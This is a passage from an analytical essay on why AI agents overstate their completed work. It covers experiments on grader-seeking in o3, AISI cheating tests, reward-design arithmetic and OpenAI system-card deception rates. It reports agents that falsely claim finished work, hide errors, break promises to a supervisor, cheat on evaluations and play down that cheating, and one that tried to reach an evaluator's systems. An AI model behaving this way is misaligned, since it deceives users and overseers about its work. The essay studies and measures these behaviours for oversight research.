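| Severe cases per session | 2 ÷ 1,000 | 0.2% |

To convert the first rate into the third, one also needs to know how often the agent leaves work incomplete. In OverclaimBench, agents left 67.9% of reviews incomplete and misled in 80.4% of those, so the share of all runs with a misleading report was:

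0.679 × 0.804 ≈ 0.546

Now suppose the same agents get easier work and leave only 5% of it incomplete, but report their gaps no more honestly than before:

0.05 × 0.804 ≈ 0.040

The rate per session falls from about 55% to 4% even though the agents handle gaps the same way. Zhang did not count how many real sessions contained unfinished work, so nobody can convert those results into a rate per incomplete task. Even if someone could, the studies would not be fully comparable, because severe overselling is a much narrower category than misleading reporting.

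Rates based on developers' complaints are even harder to interpret. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer corrected or objected to an agent. They found 16,118 such episodes, and 22.6% involved an inaccurate report by the agent about its own work. This figure is not the share of all reports that were false, because the data leave out false reports that nobody noticed and accurate reports that nobody complained about.

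Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of these episodes, while episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message. The share can grow even as false reports become less common. For example, if episodes fall from 10 to 5 per hundred messages and those involving false reports fall from 2 to 1.5, the share rises from 20% to 30%.

The right denominator depends on the decision. Someone estimating how many misleading reports users will receive needs the rate per session, and someone comparing how two agents report work they left unfinished needs the rate per incomplete task. A manager who has just read "I reviewed every file" needs the share of such claims that are false. The OverclaimBench counts give a minimum for that share. Agents made 409 false claims of a full review and at most 366 true ones, because only 366 runs touched every file. Even if the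 agent claimed a full review in every one of those 366 runs, 53% of the claims were false.

### False reports with more than one explanation

When an agent's report contradicts the transcript, we can tell that the report is false, but not why the agent made it. Sonnet 5 claimed to have read 240 proofs when it had opened only one, which could be strategic misreporting, a sincere error or a learned habit.

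Other false reports look more like accidents. In one of Yang and colleagues' sessions, an agent added four items to a to-do list of six and reported a total of 14. This meets the definition of an overclaim, but it could easily be a counting error. An agent can also repeat a false claim from a subagent. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 may pass on subagents' reports without verifying them.

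Some transcripts are more suggestive. In one of Guo and colleagues' medical tasks, the agent logged "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose, so it had evidence against its answer. But the log would look the same whether the agent was trying to please a grader or just had a habit of always supplying an answer.

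## Testing whether the inflation is strategic, sincere or habitual

Once an overseer finds that an agent inflates its reports, five tests can help show why. The overseer checks whether the agent had evidence against its report, whether it admits the gap between the report and the actual result when asked, and whether its written reasoning mentions that gap or the grader. The overseer also checks whether the report changes with the agent's beliefs about reward, and whether the same model overrates work in which it has no stake. Every result fits more than one explanation, so the tests are much more useful together.

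*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a reason to test whether overclaiming is strategic. Developers can already use ordinary methods to reduce misleading behaviour that is not strategic, without deciding which examples count as deception. But a model that deceives strategically and understands its situation may work against those methods. The paper also notes that it is often unclear whether the false statements in existing tests are strategic.

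### Did the agent have contrary evidence?

An agent cannot strategically hide a gap it has no evidence of. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, has its judge count a false report as deception only if the agent had received the relevant true information and the falsehood could mislead the recipient's next decision. The judge treats a calculation mistake as honest only if nothing shows that the agent had received contrary facts. The overclaims that Smyth and colleagues counted also contradicted evidence the agent had received.

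However, an agent can receive information without using it. In the 40-file review, the agent gets no message that nine files are missing. To notice the gap, it has to compare the list of file names with the files it opened over many steps. Even an explicit failure message may have little effect. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents pass over messages such as "file not found" because each is a short text at one step, with no penalty and no instruction about how to respond.

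The overseer can make the evidence harder to miss. In half of the runs, just before the final report, the software adds the line "31 of 40 files opened" and names the other nine. If the false claims nearly disappear in those runs, the agent had probably lost track of which files it had opened, but if they continue, sincere error is unlikely.

The added line can also make the result misleading, because it suggests that someone is counting, and a strategic agent might correct its report for that reason. A useful control is to tell the agent that the system records file coverage, without giving the figures. This should make a strategic agent more honest, but a sincere agent would still have no reason to think that it missed anything. It might go back and check, though.

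### Does the agent admit the gap when asked?

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described his experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He had asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

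On another occasion an agent ran a script to set up new machines, got error messages, and reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt found that the machines didn't work, the agent readily explained that the script had failed.

Quick admissions like these are evidence against sincere error, since an agent whose best estimate was that it had finished would presumably say so again, but they don't distinguish strategy from habit. When asked directly, a strategic agent may admit the gap because the question changes which answer is likely to earn approval, and a habitual agent may admit it because the question makes it check the evidence for the first time.

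An agent may also discover that its report was wrong only after it is questioned. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent said its fix ensured that certain database tables would exist. It re-examined its code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors, and it then found that the code was discarding every database command. Because the agent's admission came from this later check, it reveals little about what evidence the agent had when it wrote the report.

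Some agents may simply agree with anyone who sounds doubtful. Yang and colleagues' cases can't show how common admissions are, because they selected sessions in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had conceded. An overseer can get a better figure by asking a neutral question, such as "Which files did you not open?", before the agent can use its tools again. The overseer should also ask it after complete reviews. If the agent confesses to gaps that don't exist, its other confessions mean less. (Developers who train agents to confess will also get more admissions, whatever caused the original overclaims.)

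The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got less reassuring results in July 2026. Its cyber tests require a model to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action that breaks those rules as cheating, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Every model it tested tried to cheat in some runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each.

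AISI then asked the models about their behaviour and found that they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but called it permitted, which AISI says could be a genuine misunderstanding. Constantin makes the broader claim that most of the models would not admit they had done anything wrong.

These results conflict with Greenblatt's less than they seem to. He asked whether the agent had finished its work, which is usually clear from the transcript. AISI asked about prohibited or suspicious actions, so the model also had to judge what the rules allowed. A model that searched the internet for a solution could report the search accurately and still deny that it had cheated. The models and tasks also differed, and Greenblatt reports one heavy user's impressions without a measured rate.

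AISI's result still means that an agent's denial is poor evidence of sincere error. In the 40-file case, the overseer should ask the agent which files it didn't open and compare the answer with the transcript, rather than ask whether it misbehaved.

### Does its reasoning mention the gap or the grader?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. If the agent assigned 40 files writes in its chain of thought "nine files are left, but a complete review will score better" and then claims to have reviewed all 40, the overseer has strong evidence of strategic misreporting, though most cases are less clear.

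*Trilemma* (2026) tested agents that had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task for someone. Of the 135 that pursued the task, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled without stating anything specifically false. Twenty of the 41 acknowledged the deception in their reasoning. Of those 20, 18 then argued away their doubts about it, and 12 came to treat the false claim as true.

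Those 12 agents are hard to classify as either strategic or sincere, because each began with a reason to doubt its claim and ended with reasoning that supported the claim. An overseer who read only the end of the reasoning would find a sincere mistake. The agents were speaking for Alice, so the rates may differ when agents report on their own work, but the same shift from doubt to support could happen there. The 40-file agent might note that nine files remain, decide that they are probably generated code, and conclude that it has reviewed everything that matters.

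A lack of reasoning about an action is weaker evidence. AISI found that models often did not reason about the actions it classed as cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for those actions. In other runs, a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Højmark and colleagues compared reasoning with behaviour in two versions of OpenAI's o3. The models reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without mentioning a grader in their reasoning. The paper also cites Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

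Instructing an agent to be honest can make its reasoning less informative. When *Trilemma* added the instruction "never lie on Alice's behalf", false claims did not become less common, and the number the agents did not acknowledge in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16. This is a small effect from 100 agents and five models. It suggests that the instruction led agents to skip over their doubts instead of acting on them, so an overseer should read the reasoning both before and after adding such a rule.

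### Does the report change with beliefs about reward?

Strategic misreporting depends by definition on what the agent expects to be rewarded, so the most direct test is to change that expectation and see whether the behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, published such an experiment in July 2026. They altered a model's beliefs through training, in four steps:

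1. *Describe two opposite worlds.* In one, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the two preferences are the other way round.
2. *Turn each description into documents.* A language model writes a large collection of invented memos, news articles, academic papers and so on. They describe what the grader and the leadership want, but never show an AI acting on it, so the model under test has no behaviour to copy.
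3. *Train one copy of the model on each collection.* Each copy learns to predict the text and absorbs its claims as facts.
4. *Give both copies the same task.* The prompt says nothing about what the grader prefers. Any difference between the copies should come from the beliefs they absorbed.

In the main honesty task, the model could finish a coding job only with a restricted file-editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. Højmark and colleagues ran the task about 300 times in each condition and counted how often the model broke its promise. They used two checkpoints of o3, one saved early in its reinforcement learning and one saved late. Neither had received safety training.

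| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model with a fixed habit of breaking promises would break about as many in both conditions, while one that followed its developer's leadership would break more when the grader rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader would reward. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, it reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether tests pass, planned to make the promise and then use the tool, and called this "explicit deception".

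The difference between the conditions is more reliable than either rate alone. Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent. The late checkpoint stayed near its original level when the documents said that the grader rewards completion. That would make sense if it already expected this, though the experiment did not establish that it did.

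Another task penalised the same models unless they falsified regulatory reports. Falsifying a report is closer to overclaiming than breaking a promise is. The grader's supposed preference again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

#### Why the documents describe two preferences

An early version of the experiment described only one authority's preference, which left the results ambiguous. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that the grader likes it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences, so that the model could not satisfy both.

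They tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because its training had not fully worked.

They also tested o3 at four checkpoints on 14 sets of coding tasks, using harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's preferences influenced o3's choices more as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, so o3 was not just becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

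#### Why stating the preference in the prompt is weaker

An overseer could write in the prompt that the grader rewards admitted gaps, and write the opposite in other runs. This is much cheaper than training two copies, and most companies that use an agent can't retrain it. But the agent may not believe the statement, or it may recognise the test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants.

Højmark and colleagues tried the method that needs fewer resources, using coding styles. Models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt also included an instruction to consider each authority. With that instruction, both o3 checkpoints tended to follow the grader's preferences, but the late checkpoint did not do so more consistently than the early one. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink any effect of the prompt.

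GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of a problem. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, it favoured the grader over the two other authorities by 19 and 40 percentage points. When the researchers added a one-line label meant to prompt reasoning about the test itself, it favoured the other authorities over the grader by 9 and 5 points. In some transcripts, the model treated the stated preference as a trap.

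The argument that the prompt method ranks the o3 checkpoints wrongly depends partly on trusting the document method, which ranked them as the researchers expected. The reversal in GPT-5.5 counts against the prompt method even if the document method is wrong, because a measure that changes sign after one added line is a poor guide to how strongly a model tracks reward.

An overseer who can only change the prompt can still get some evidence by varying how it describes the grader. If the 40-file agent's false claims fall sharply under many different descriptions, its reports probably depend on expected approval. If the false claims remain as frequent, the agent may be indifferent to reward, or it may have ignored or disbelieved the descriptions.

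#### What the result does not show about released models

The 87% and 9% figures come from a version of o3 that OpenAI did not release. Safety training might have made the finished model less sensitive to graders or taught it to satisfy a different grader, and the experiment does not show which. The rise during training comes from a single run of one model family. Most of the tasks were short, whereas overclaiming is a particular problem in long ones.

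Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the method repeatedly before it worked reliably, so a team that found no effect in a new model could not be sure that the model ignores graders.

The paper has some evidence about released models, but it concerns coding style, not honesty. Given two ways of building a list, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b favoured the one the grader preferred by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to a Chinese model.

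### Does the model overrate work in which it has no stake?

If a model recognises that other agents' reviews are incomplete but calls its own incomplete review complete, poor judgement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it overrates everyone's work, sincere error becomes more likely, and such error could explain the inflated forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues recorded.

For the 40-file review, the overseer opens a new session with the same model, gives it the transcript of an earlier run, and asks how many files the agent opened. Greenblatt found that a separate copy of the model, told to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions, gave a reasonably accurate account in fairly simple cases. So the model could often recognise the kind of problem that it played down in its own reports.

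This doesn't show that having a stake caused the difference, because a reviewer starts with a clean context and a single question, while the original agent writes its report after hours of work. To separate the effect of stake from the effect of context, the overseer can give reviewers identical transcripts and vary only what it says about them. It can tell some reviewers that the work is their own and that their score depends on it, and tell the others that the work came from a different system and that nothing depends on their verdict.

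#### Reports that persuade reviewers

A reviewer with no stake in the result can still repeat the original agent's overclaim. Greenblatt saw agents' reports convince reviewers of achievements that weren't real, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews.

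The overseer should therefore write the reviewer's instructions and run the test both with and without the original report. If the reviewer counts 31 files from the transcript alone but accepts 40 after reading the report, the report misled it. Without that comparison, the overseer might wrongly conclude that the model can't count.

In another case, Greenblatt had several agents work separately on improving a score, then asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was plainly cheating. The merging model didn't flag this clearly, but it identified the approach as cheating as soon as he asked. It had not cheated itself and had no obvious reason to protect the agent that had, so this looks more like a general habit of presenting work favourably than an attempt to protect its own score.

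### The tests applied to the 40-file review

The table shows what each kind of agent would probably do. Real agents may be less tidy.

| Test | What the overseer does | Strategic misreporting | Sincere error | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence | Lists the nine unopened files just before the report | Still claims 40 if that seems to pay | Reports 31 | Often still claims 40 |
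| Admission | Asks which files the agent did not open | Names the nine if honesty now seems to pay, and may otherwise deny the gap | Says there were none, unless the question makes it check | Names the nine |
| Reasoning | Reads what the agent wrote before its report | May weigh the gap against approval, or leave both out | Treats the review as complete | Mentions neither the gap nor the grader |
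| Beliefs about reward | Compares copies with opposite beliefs about the grader | Claims 40 in one condition and admits 31 in the other | Claims 40 in both | Claims 40 in both |
| No stake | Gives the model another agent's transcript without the report | Counts 31 | Makes a similar mistake | Usually counts 31 |

### Apparent-success-seeking and the reflex argument

Greenblatt saw agents act as if they were trying to look successful, sometimes at the expense of doing the work, and calls this *apparent-success-seeking*. He attributes it more to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks than to any coherent plan to deceive. An agent that skipped the part most likely to fail visibly, and didn't mention it, may have scored higher than one that tried and failed.

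Greenblatt presents this as speculation. He had no access to the training, and he used the models on unusually hard and long tasks. His observations are mostly about Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer models. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. But his account explains why an agent might oversell its work and then admit the truth when asked. If training mostly shaped unprompted reports, it may have had little effect on answers to direct questions.

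Arguably, these behaviours are closer to reflexes than to the pursuit of any goal. An agent pursuing approval should adapt to what it learns during a conversation, whereas a reflex stays the same. Suppose a user explains that overselling is unwelcome, and the agent agrees, accurately explains why it is unhelpful, and then oversells its next piece of work. It would be hard to explain this as an attempt to please the user.

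Greenblatt's attempts to stop the behaviour provide some support. He wrote instructions telling the agent to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early, but it often ignored them. Adding a checklist helped somewhat. He then set up the software so that the agent could stop only after stating that it had completed the checklist, and it sometimes said so when it had not.

But the argument depends on the agent wanting the user's approval. An agent that wants a grader's approval has no reason to stop overselling when a user objects, unless it thinks the grader will agree with the user. The late o3 checkpoint behaved much like this, breaking its promise 87% of the time after learning that its developer's leadership wanted honesty and the grader wanted the task finished. Telling an agent that overselling is unwelcome therefore can't show whether it oversells out of habit or to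 win a grader's approval. The overseer has to change what the agent believes about the grader to distinguish the two.

Some of Greenblatt's own observations are hard to explain as a single habit. The agent responded much more readily to a hint from a human user than to an AI reviewer's finding that work was missing. It often gave the reviewer excuses, such as time limits that did not exist. When Greenblatt blocked one way of stopping early, others appeared. The agent may have learned many separate habits, each with its own trigger, but if it has enough of them, there is little difference between habit and strategy.

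AISI also saw models behave flexibly, often trying several ways of cheating, sometimes within one run. When a task was accidentally impossible, one model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. That is hardly a reflex, but it shows persistence in getting a result and doesn't show how the model writes its reports.

Højmark and colleagues found a further link between learning a fixed trick and paying attention to graders in general. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks in which they could earn reward by editing the tests. When the researchers gave these models documents about the coding style the grader preferred, which never mentioned editing tests, both followed the grader more than the original models had. The average difference rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

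The reflex argument may still hold for the agents Greenblatt used, because the o3 checkpoints came from another company, had no safety training, and worked on short tasks where honesty openly conflicted with completion. The early checkpoint also fits the argument fairly well, since its promise-breaking changed by only 16 points. Reinforcement learning may first produce habits and later make some of them depend on beliefs about the grader, but two checkpoints from one run are too few to establish that order.

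Both findings can be true of the same model. It might track a grader when a task resembles its training, with automatic tests and a clear score, and act out of habit in an ordinary exchange with a user. Running the document experiment on closing reports in both settings would test this.

### Which results justify which diagnosis

A diagnosis of *strategic misreporting* requires that the agent's reports change clearly when its beliefs about reward change. The agent must also have had evidence that its report was wrong, and the case is stronger if it still claims 40 files after reading the names of the nine it missed. If it judges other agents' work accurately, confusion is a less likely explanation. Reasoning that mentions the grader would strengthen the diagnosis, but the absence of such reasoning should not overturn it.

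*Sincere error* is the best explanation if the agent corrects its report once the evidence is clear, makes the same claim whatever it believes about the grader, and makes similar mistakes about other agents' work. The agent may also deny inflating its report when asked, which is consistent with sincere error but only weak evidence for it.

*Learned habit* is harder to establish. The agent has the evidence, admits the gap when asked and judges other work well, yet its reports don't change with its beliefs about reward. That last finding is a null result, and the method may have failed to change the agent's beliefs, so the overseer should also look for positive signs of habit. One sign would be the same closing message after opening 12 files as after opening 31. Another would be that the report's accuracy depends on its format. If the agent lists the files accurately in a table but claims all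 40 whenever it writes a closing paragraph, the false claim probably comes from how it learned to write closing paragraphs.

The inflation probably has mixed causes, because training doesn't force a model to learn a single reason for writing a sentence that scores well. The causes can also vary with the task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input rather than a fixed trait, since a model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary chat but reason about graders in coding tasks. Causes can even mix within a single run, as in the *Trilemma* agents that argued themselves out of their doubts.

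An overseer can estimate the mix of causes by making the changes one after another. Suppose the agent falsely claims a full review in 80 of 100 incomplete runs. It does so in 50 when the nine missing files are listed before the report, and in 20 when it also believes that the grader rewards admitted gaps. About 30 of the original 80 false claims then seem to depend on missing or neglected evidence and another 30 on expected reward. The remaining 20 seem to depend on neither, so habit is their most likely cause.

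The shares are rough because some false claims would respond to either change, and these are counted under whichever change comes first. If the overseer changes the belief about reward first and false claims fall from 80 to 35, then by that measure 45 of them depend on expected reward. The overseer should run the changes in both orders and report a range, which here would put the strategic share between 30 and 45 of the 80 false claims.

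## Removing the reward for a false report

If tests suggest that some of an agent's false claims depend on expected reward, the developer can try to remove the reward for those claims. How much has to change depends mainly on how often the grader catches a false report.

### When admitting failure pays

Suppose the agent knows that it left nine of the 40 files unopened, and it can either claim a full review or admit the gap. A claim that the grader accepts earns 1. The grader detects a false claim with probability *d*, and the agent then loses *L*. An admission earns *a*. On average, the false claim earns:

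(1 − d) × 1 − d × L = 1 − d(1 + L)

Admission is therefore at least as good when:

a ≥ 1 − d(1 + L)

If an undetected false claim earns 1, a detected one earns −0.5, and the grader detects 30% of them, a false claim earns 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 on average. Admitting failure therefore has to earn at least 0.55 to remove the incentive to lie. If admitting failure earned nothing, the grader would have to detect at least two thirds of false claims, at the same penalty, to remove that incentive.

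Training reinforces whichever report scores better on average, so the inequality predicts what an agent will learn to write even if the agent never makes this calculation and knows nothing about its grader. For the same reason, retraining an agent with new rewards may change a habit that would persist if the agent were only told about new rules.

A harsher penalty can make up for poor detection. If the grader detects only 10% of false claims, raising the deduction from 0.5 to 3.5 keeps the reward required for admitting failure at 0.55. But graders also reject true claims by mistake. If this one rejects 5% of them, the harsher penalty cuts the average reward for a finished job from 0.925 to 0.775, and the agent may learn to hedge reports of work it did properly.

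### What the reward for admission costs

If a developer rewarded an admission of failure almost as much as a success, the agent would have little reason to finish any task.

Suppose that trying to finish the job costs the agent *c*, measured in the same units as the reward, and succeeds with probability *p*. An agent that tries earns 1 if it succeeds and *a* if it fails and says so. An agent that gives up at once and says so earns *a*. Trying pays when:

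p + (1 − p)a − c ≥ a

which simplifies to:

p(1 − a) ≥ c

If *a* is 0.55 and effort subtracts 0.1 from the agent's payoff, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is at least 22%. If *a* is 0.9, the agent gains nothing by trying, even if success is certain.

Honest reporting needs a high *a* and hard work needs a low one, but better detection reduces the conflict. In the table, the penalty stays at 0.5 and the cost of effort at 0.1.

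| False claims detected | Smallest reward that makes admission pay | Chance of success needed to make trying pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 67% |
| 30% | 0.55 | 22% |
| 60% | 0.10 | 11% |

A developer with poor detection can still get honest reports by rewarding admissions of failure, but the agent will then give up and admit failure on jobs that it had an even chance of finishing. One way to avoid this is to scale the reward for an admission to the work done, so that an agent that admits to reading 31 files gets more than one that admits to reading 12. The grader then has to count the files each agent read, which again requires good detection.

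### An agent that believes it succeeded

The first inequality assumes that the agent knows it failed. If it instead gives its claim a probability *q* of being true, claiming success earns:

q + (1 − q)(1 − d(1 + L)) = 1 − (1 − q) × d(1 + L)

The sincere agent puts *q* at 0.97 after the 40-file review. With the same detection rate and penalty as before, it expects 1 − 0.03 × 0.45 = 0.9865 from claiming a full review. The reward for admitting an incomplete review would have to be at least that much to change its report, and a reward that high would remove nearly all its incentive to do the work.

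Training on results rather than beliefs doesn't help much. Suppose *a* is 0.6, comfortably above the 0.55 that known failures require. Claiming success still earns more on average whenever at least one claim in eight is true. If nothing in the agent's context separates its good reviews from its bad ones, training will therefore strengthen the claim in both. A reward for admitting failure works on failures that the agent can recognise. (Scoring rules, which reward accurate probabilities, are meant for the others.)

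### Graders who see only part of the work

So far *d* has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends on what the grader can see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when the grader sees only part of the work. They studied *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of attempts and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Earlier theorists had assumed that these people see everything, but Lang and colleagues expected this to change soon, as AI systems did more of their work in the background.

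In this model, the agent sees the full state of the computer, but the person sees only a log. The person forms a belief about what probably happened and scores the attempt by its expected value under that belief. Training therefore favours attempts that look best in the log.

The main example is an agent that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics cards. The CUDA installation may fail, and the agent can either let the error message appear in the log or add a short instruction that discards it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never attempted the installation or it tried, failed and hid the error.

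Suppose, with invented scores, that the person values a visible failure at −1, a hidden failure at −3, and no attempt at 0. If the person thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, a silent log scores 0.2 × −3 = −0.6. That is higher than the −1 for an error message, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. If the person's estimate rises above one in three, the error message scores higher and the agent leaves it in. Lang and colleagues derived a threshold of this kind for their own version, and simulated agents changed their behaviour at the predicted point.

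An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if the person's average overestimate of its work and the score the person gives are both higher than they would be for an agent that does what is actually best. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it covers an agent that hides errors out of habit as well as one that does so to win approval.

Suspicious graders cause a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can switch on a long, detailed log the person would rather not read. If the person assumes that silence means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: the agent corrects the person's underestimate, but doing so makes the outcome worse. They prove that whenever the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, an agent trained on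 how its behaviour looks will show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

Telling graders to be more suspicious therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. Lang and colleagues also tried accounting for the grader's limited view during training. In four small tests with a simulated grader, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour and the adjusted version produced it three times, though they attributed one of the three to luck. The adjustment requires the developer to know what the grader would believe after seeing each possible log, which is difficult for anything larger than a toy example.

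The analysis probably understates the problem for closing reports, because it assumes that what the person sees depends only on the state of the computer. It leaves out agents that tell the person how things went. An agent that writes "all 40 files" in its closing report is producing the evidence the grader will use to judge it.

### Training on tasks that cannot be done

If the developer builds a task that cannot be completed, any claim of success is false, so *d* is close to 1 however little of the work the grader can see. A false claim then earns about −*L*, so even a small reward for admitting failure is enough. The developer also loses no useful effort on that task, because *p* is zero.

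OpenAI used this method on GPT-5's reasoning model, giving it impossible coding jobs, broken tools and missing inputs. It chose these settings because earlier models had been especially deceptive in them. Some coding jobs required network access or hardware that the model didn't have, and others were far too large to complete. Some tasks were only partly infeasible, so the model could not always get the reward by declining the whole job.

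OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3, on four tests:

| Test | What OpenAI measured | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks chosen to tempt the model | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts with the images removed | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions | Share on which the model rightly held back | 44% | 53% |

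The drops are large, and in the coding tests deception fell for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. But the first three tests closely resemble the training, and the model improved least on AbstentionBench, which other researchers built for a broader purpose. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the training, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

OpenAI looked for the same improvement in ordinary use by having a second model read the chains of thought from a large set of conversations representative of real traffic. This monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a nearly final GPT-5. On a separate set of labelled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. Deception was a broad category that included some minor matters. GPT-5 did worse than o3 on only one type, leaving out citations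 that its instructions required, often because there was nothing relevant to cite.

The drop of more than half is substantial, and it is better evidence than the impossible tasks provide because it comes from real traffic, not conversations designed to provoke a lie. But the monitor relies on the model's reasoning, so it would tend to miss false reports that the model makes without reasoning about them.

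Measured rates of deception also depend heavily on how deception is defined. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes an impossible coding task in which switching to a stricter definition reduced the measured rate from 57% to 2.1%. Figures from different testers, or from one tester in different years, therefore can't establish a trend unless the definition stayed the same.

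### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI's later reports do not show steady progress. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says the company still checks representative conversations for deception, mainly to spot sharp deteriorations. OpenAI had expanded these checks to cover two behaviours that appeared in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmation, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. These behaviours show that new ways of misleading users can appear after a developer has trained against the old ones, though neither is a false claim of success.

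The clearest setback came with the next model, GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), Apollo Research found that it lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deceptive actions in its other tests of covert behaviour. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to handle just this kind of impossible task, so an improvement in one model does not guarantee an improvement in its successors. In OpenAI's own tests on internal coding work, GPT-5.5 was also slightly worse than GPT-5.4 in several categories, including acting as though existing work was its own, though nearly all the problems were minor.

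OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the final response, and estimated that it misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The size of the drop is uncertain because OpenAI tested many categories at a lenient threshold for statistical significance and didn't correct for the number of tests. But on simulated internal coding work, the new model took seriously objectionable actions more often, though still rarely. In one case, it changed a research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false. When a user challenged the claim, the model found that the script had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it.

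AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on machine learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. The model often played down or omitted its cheating in the summary for the user, while calling it cheating in its reasoning. Better incentives ought to reduce false reports like these, which came from misreporting evidence the model had rather than from a lack of self-knowledge.

The most recent figures are much better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, and ten times as often failed to mention that its search tool was unavailable. On slightly updated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did these things nearly eight and nearly sixteen times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later the same month as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the tests at the models' highest reasoning setting and without the standard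 instructions against deception that its own products include.

The company attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout training, from the choice of text in the first stage to the grading in reinforcement learning. The figures suggest that developers can make reports much more honest, but they don't show how much of the gain came from changing rewards.

### Rewarding a separate confession

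Paying for admissions reduces the reward for finishing the job. OpenAI has tried to avoid this trade-off by asking for two reports and scoring them separately. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe the procedure:

1. *The model does the task.* A grader scores the answer in the usual way, and may be fooled.
2. *The model writes a confession.* It lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether its own answer did so, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.
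3. *A judge scores the confession for honesty alone.* The score for the original answer stands, whatever the model confesses.

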